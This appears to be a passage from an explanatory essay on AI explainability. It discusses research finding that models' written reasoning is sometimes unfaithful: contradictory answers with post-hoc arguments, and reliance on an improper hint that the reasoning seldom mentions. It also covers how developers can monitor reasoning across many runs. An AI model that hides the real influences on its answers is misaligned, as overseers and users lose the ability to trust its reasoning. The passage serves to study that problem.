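Written reasoning can also be unfaithful when nobody has planted anything. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), researchers looked for models that gave the same answer to logically contradictory questions and supported it with a different argument each time. Suppose a model says yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and also when asked the reverse. Each argument may look sensible, but at least one answer is wrong, and the arguments probably didn't determine the answers. Reasoning models also did this, though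 less than other models.

*Lie to Me* also describes work on how easily people can monitor a model from its reasoning. A model may leave out a key factor even when everything it writes is faithful, and models from different companies vary a great deal in how much they omit. Developers would have to repeat these tests on each new model, since the rates above are for models from early 2025. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally show users a summary of the reasoning, which may leave out the sentence that mattered even when the original is faithful.

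### Different help for users and developers

A user deciding whether to accept an answer needs a way to check it more than an explanation of how the network produced it. Sarkar gives the example of an AI system that writes spreadsheet formulas. Its user needs to know what the formula does, and can test it on a few rows with known results, but hardly needs to know how the model came up with it. For factual questions, users can check the answer against a source that opens beside it.

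In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) argue that people understand a system when they can change something and see a dependable effect. They imagine a clinic that uses points to decide which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. A patient gets 1 point for an abnormal heart trace, 1 for a raised level of troponin (a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle) and half a point for being over 65, and loses 1 point if the pain clearly has another cause. Patients with at least 2 points see the specialist that day. A 70-year-old with an abnormal trace has 1.5 points, and 2.5 once a blood test shows raised troponin, so anyone can see that the troponin result changed the decision. When a doctor in the example asks a chatbot what would change its recommendation, it replies that this depends on "the overall picture".

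The example is invented, and a short scoring rule can't answer most questions people ask chatbots. But a clinic could use a chatbot to help draft such a rule, have its doctors correct it, and then apply the rule without the chatbot.

When users can't check an answer, arguments against it may help them more than further arguments for it. Sarkar suggested in 2024 that a chatbot asked to explain itself should say that it can't, then offer arguments for and against its answer. Palod and colleagues' results mildly support offering arguments on both sides. But a user who knows nothing about the subject may still be unable to weigh them. The chatbot's record on similar questions, if anyone has measured it, is probably a better guide for that user than anything it writes about a single answer.

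A developer deciding whether to release a model has to predict how it will behave across millions of conversations, and can run it many times first. This makes incomplete reasoning more useful to developers than to users. Suppose a model relies on an improper hint in ten test runs, and each time there is a 25 per cent chance that its reasoning mentions the hint. A user who sees one of these answers will probably learn nothing. A developer who reads all ten has a good chance of seeing at least one mention:

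1 − 0.75¹⁰ = 94%

If the rate is only 2 per cent, the chance falls to 18 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. If a model never mentions a certain kind of influence, reading more of its reasoning won't help. Developers should therefore take it seriously when the reasoning mentions an influence, but not treat the lack of a mention as a sign of safety. They can also remove the hint, as the researchers did, and see whether the answer changes. This works whether or not the model describes its reasoning accurately.

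Internal explanations are also mainly useful to developers, since users can't inspect the weights. Developers could use a feature like the toxic persona to detect a fault before it appears in the model's answers. But technical training doesn't protect people from being misled by convincing explanations. Chromik and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists and machine-learning engineers took the output of explanation tools at face value and missed problems in the data and the models. The reliance experiments described here tested people who judged single answers or claims, so they don't show how developers would use an explanation when deciding whether to release a model. Before relying on an explanation, a developer could take the same kind of test as Chromik's participants, by using it to predict what the model will do in new cases and counting how many predictions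 are correct.
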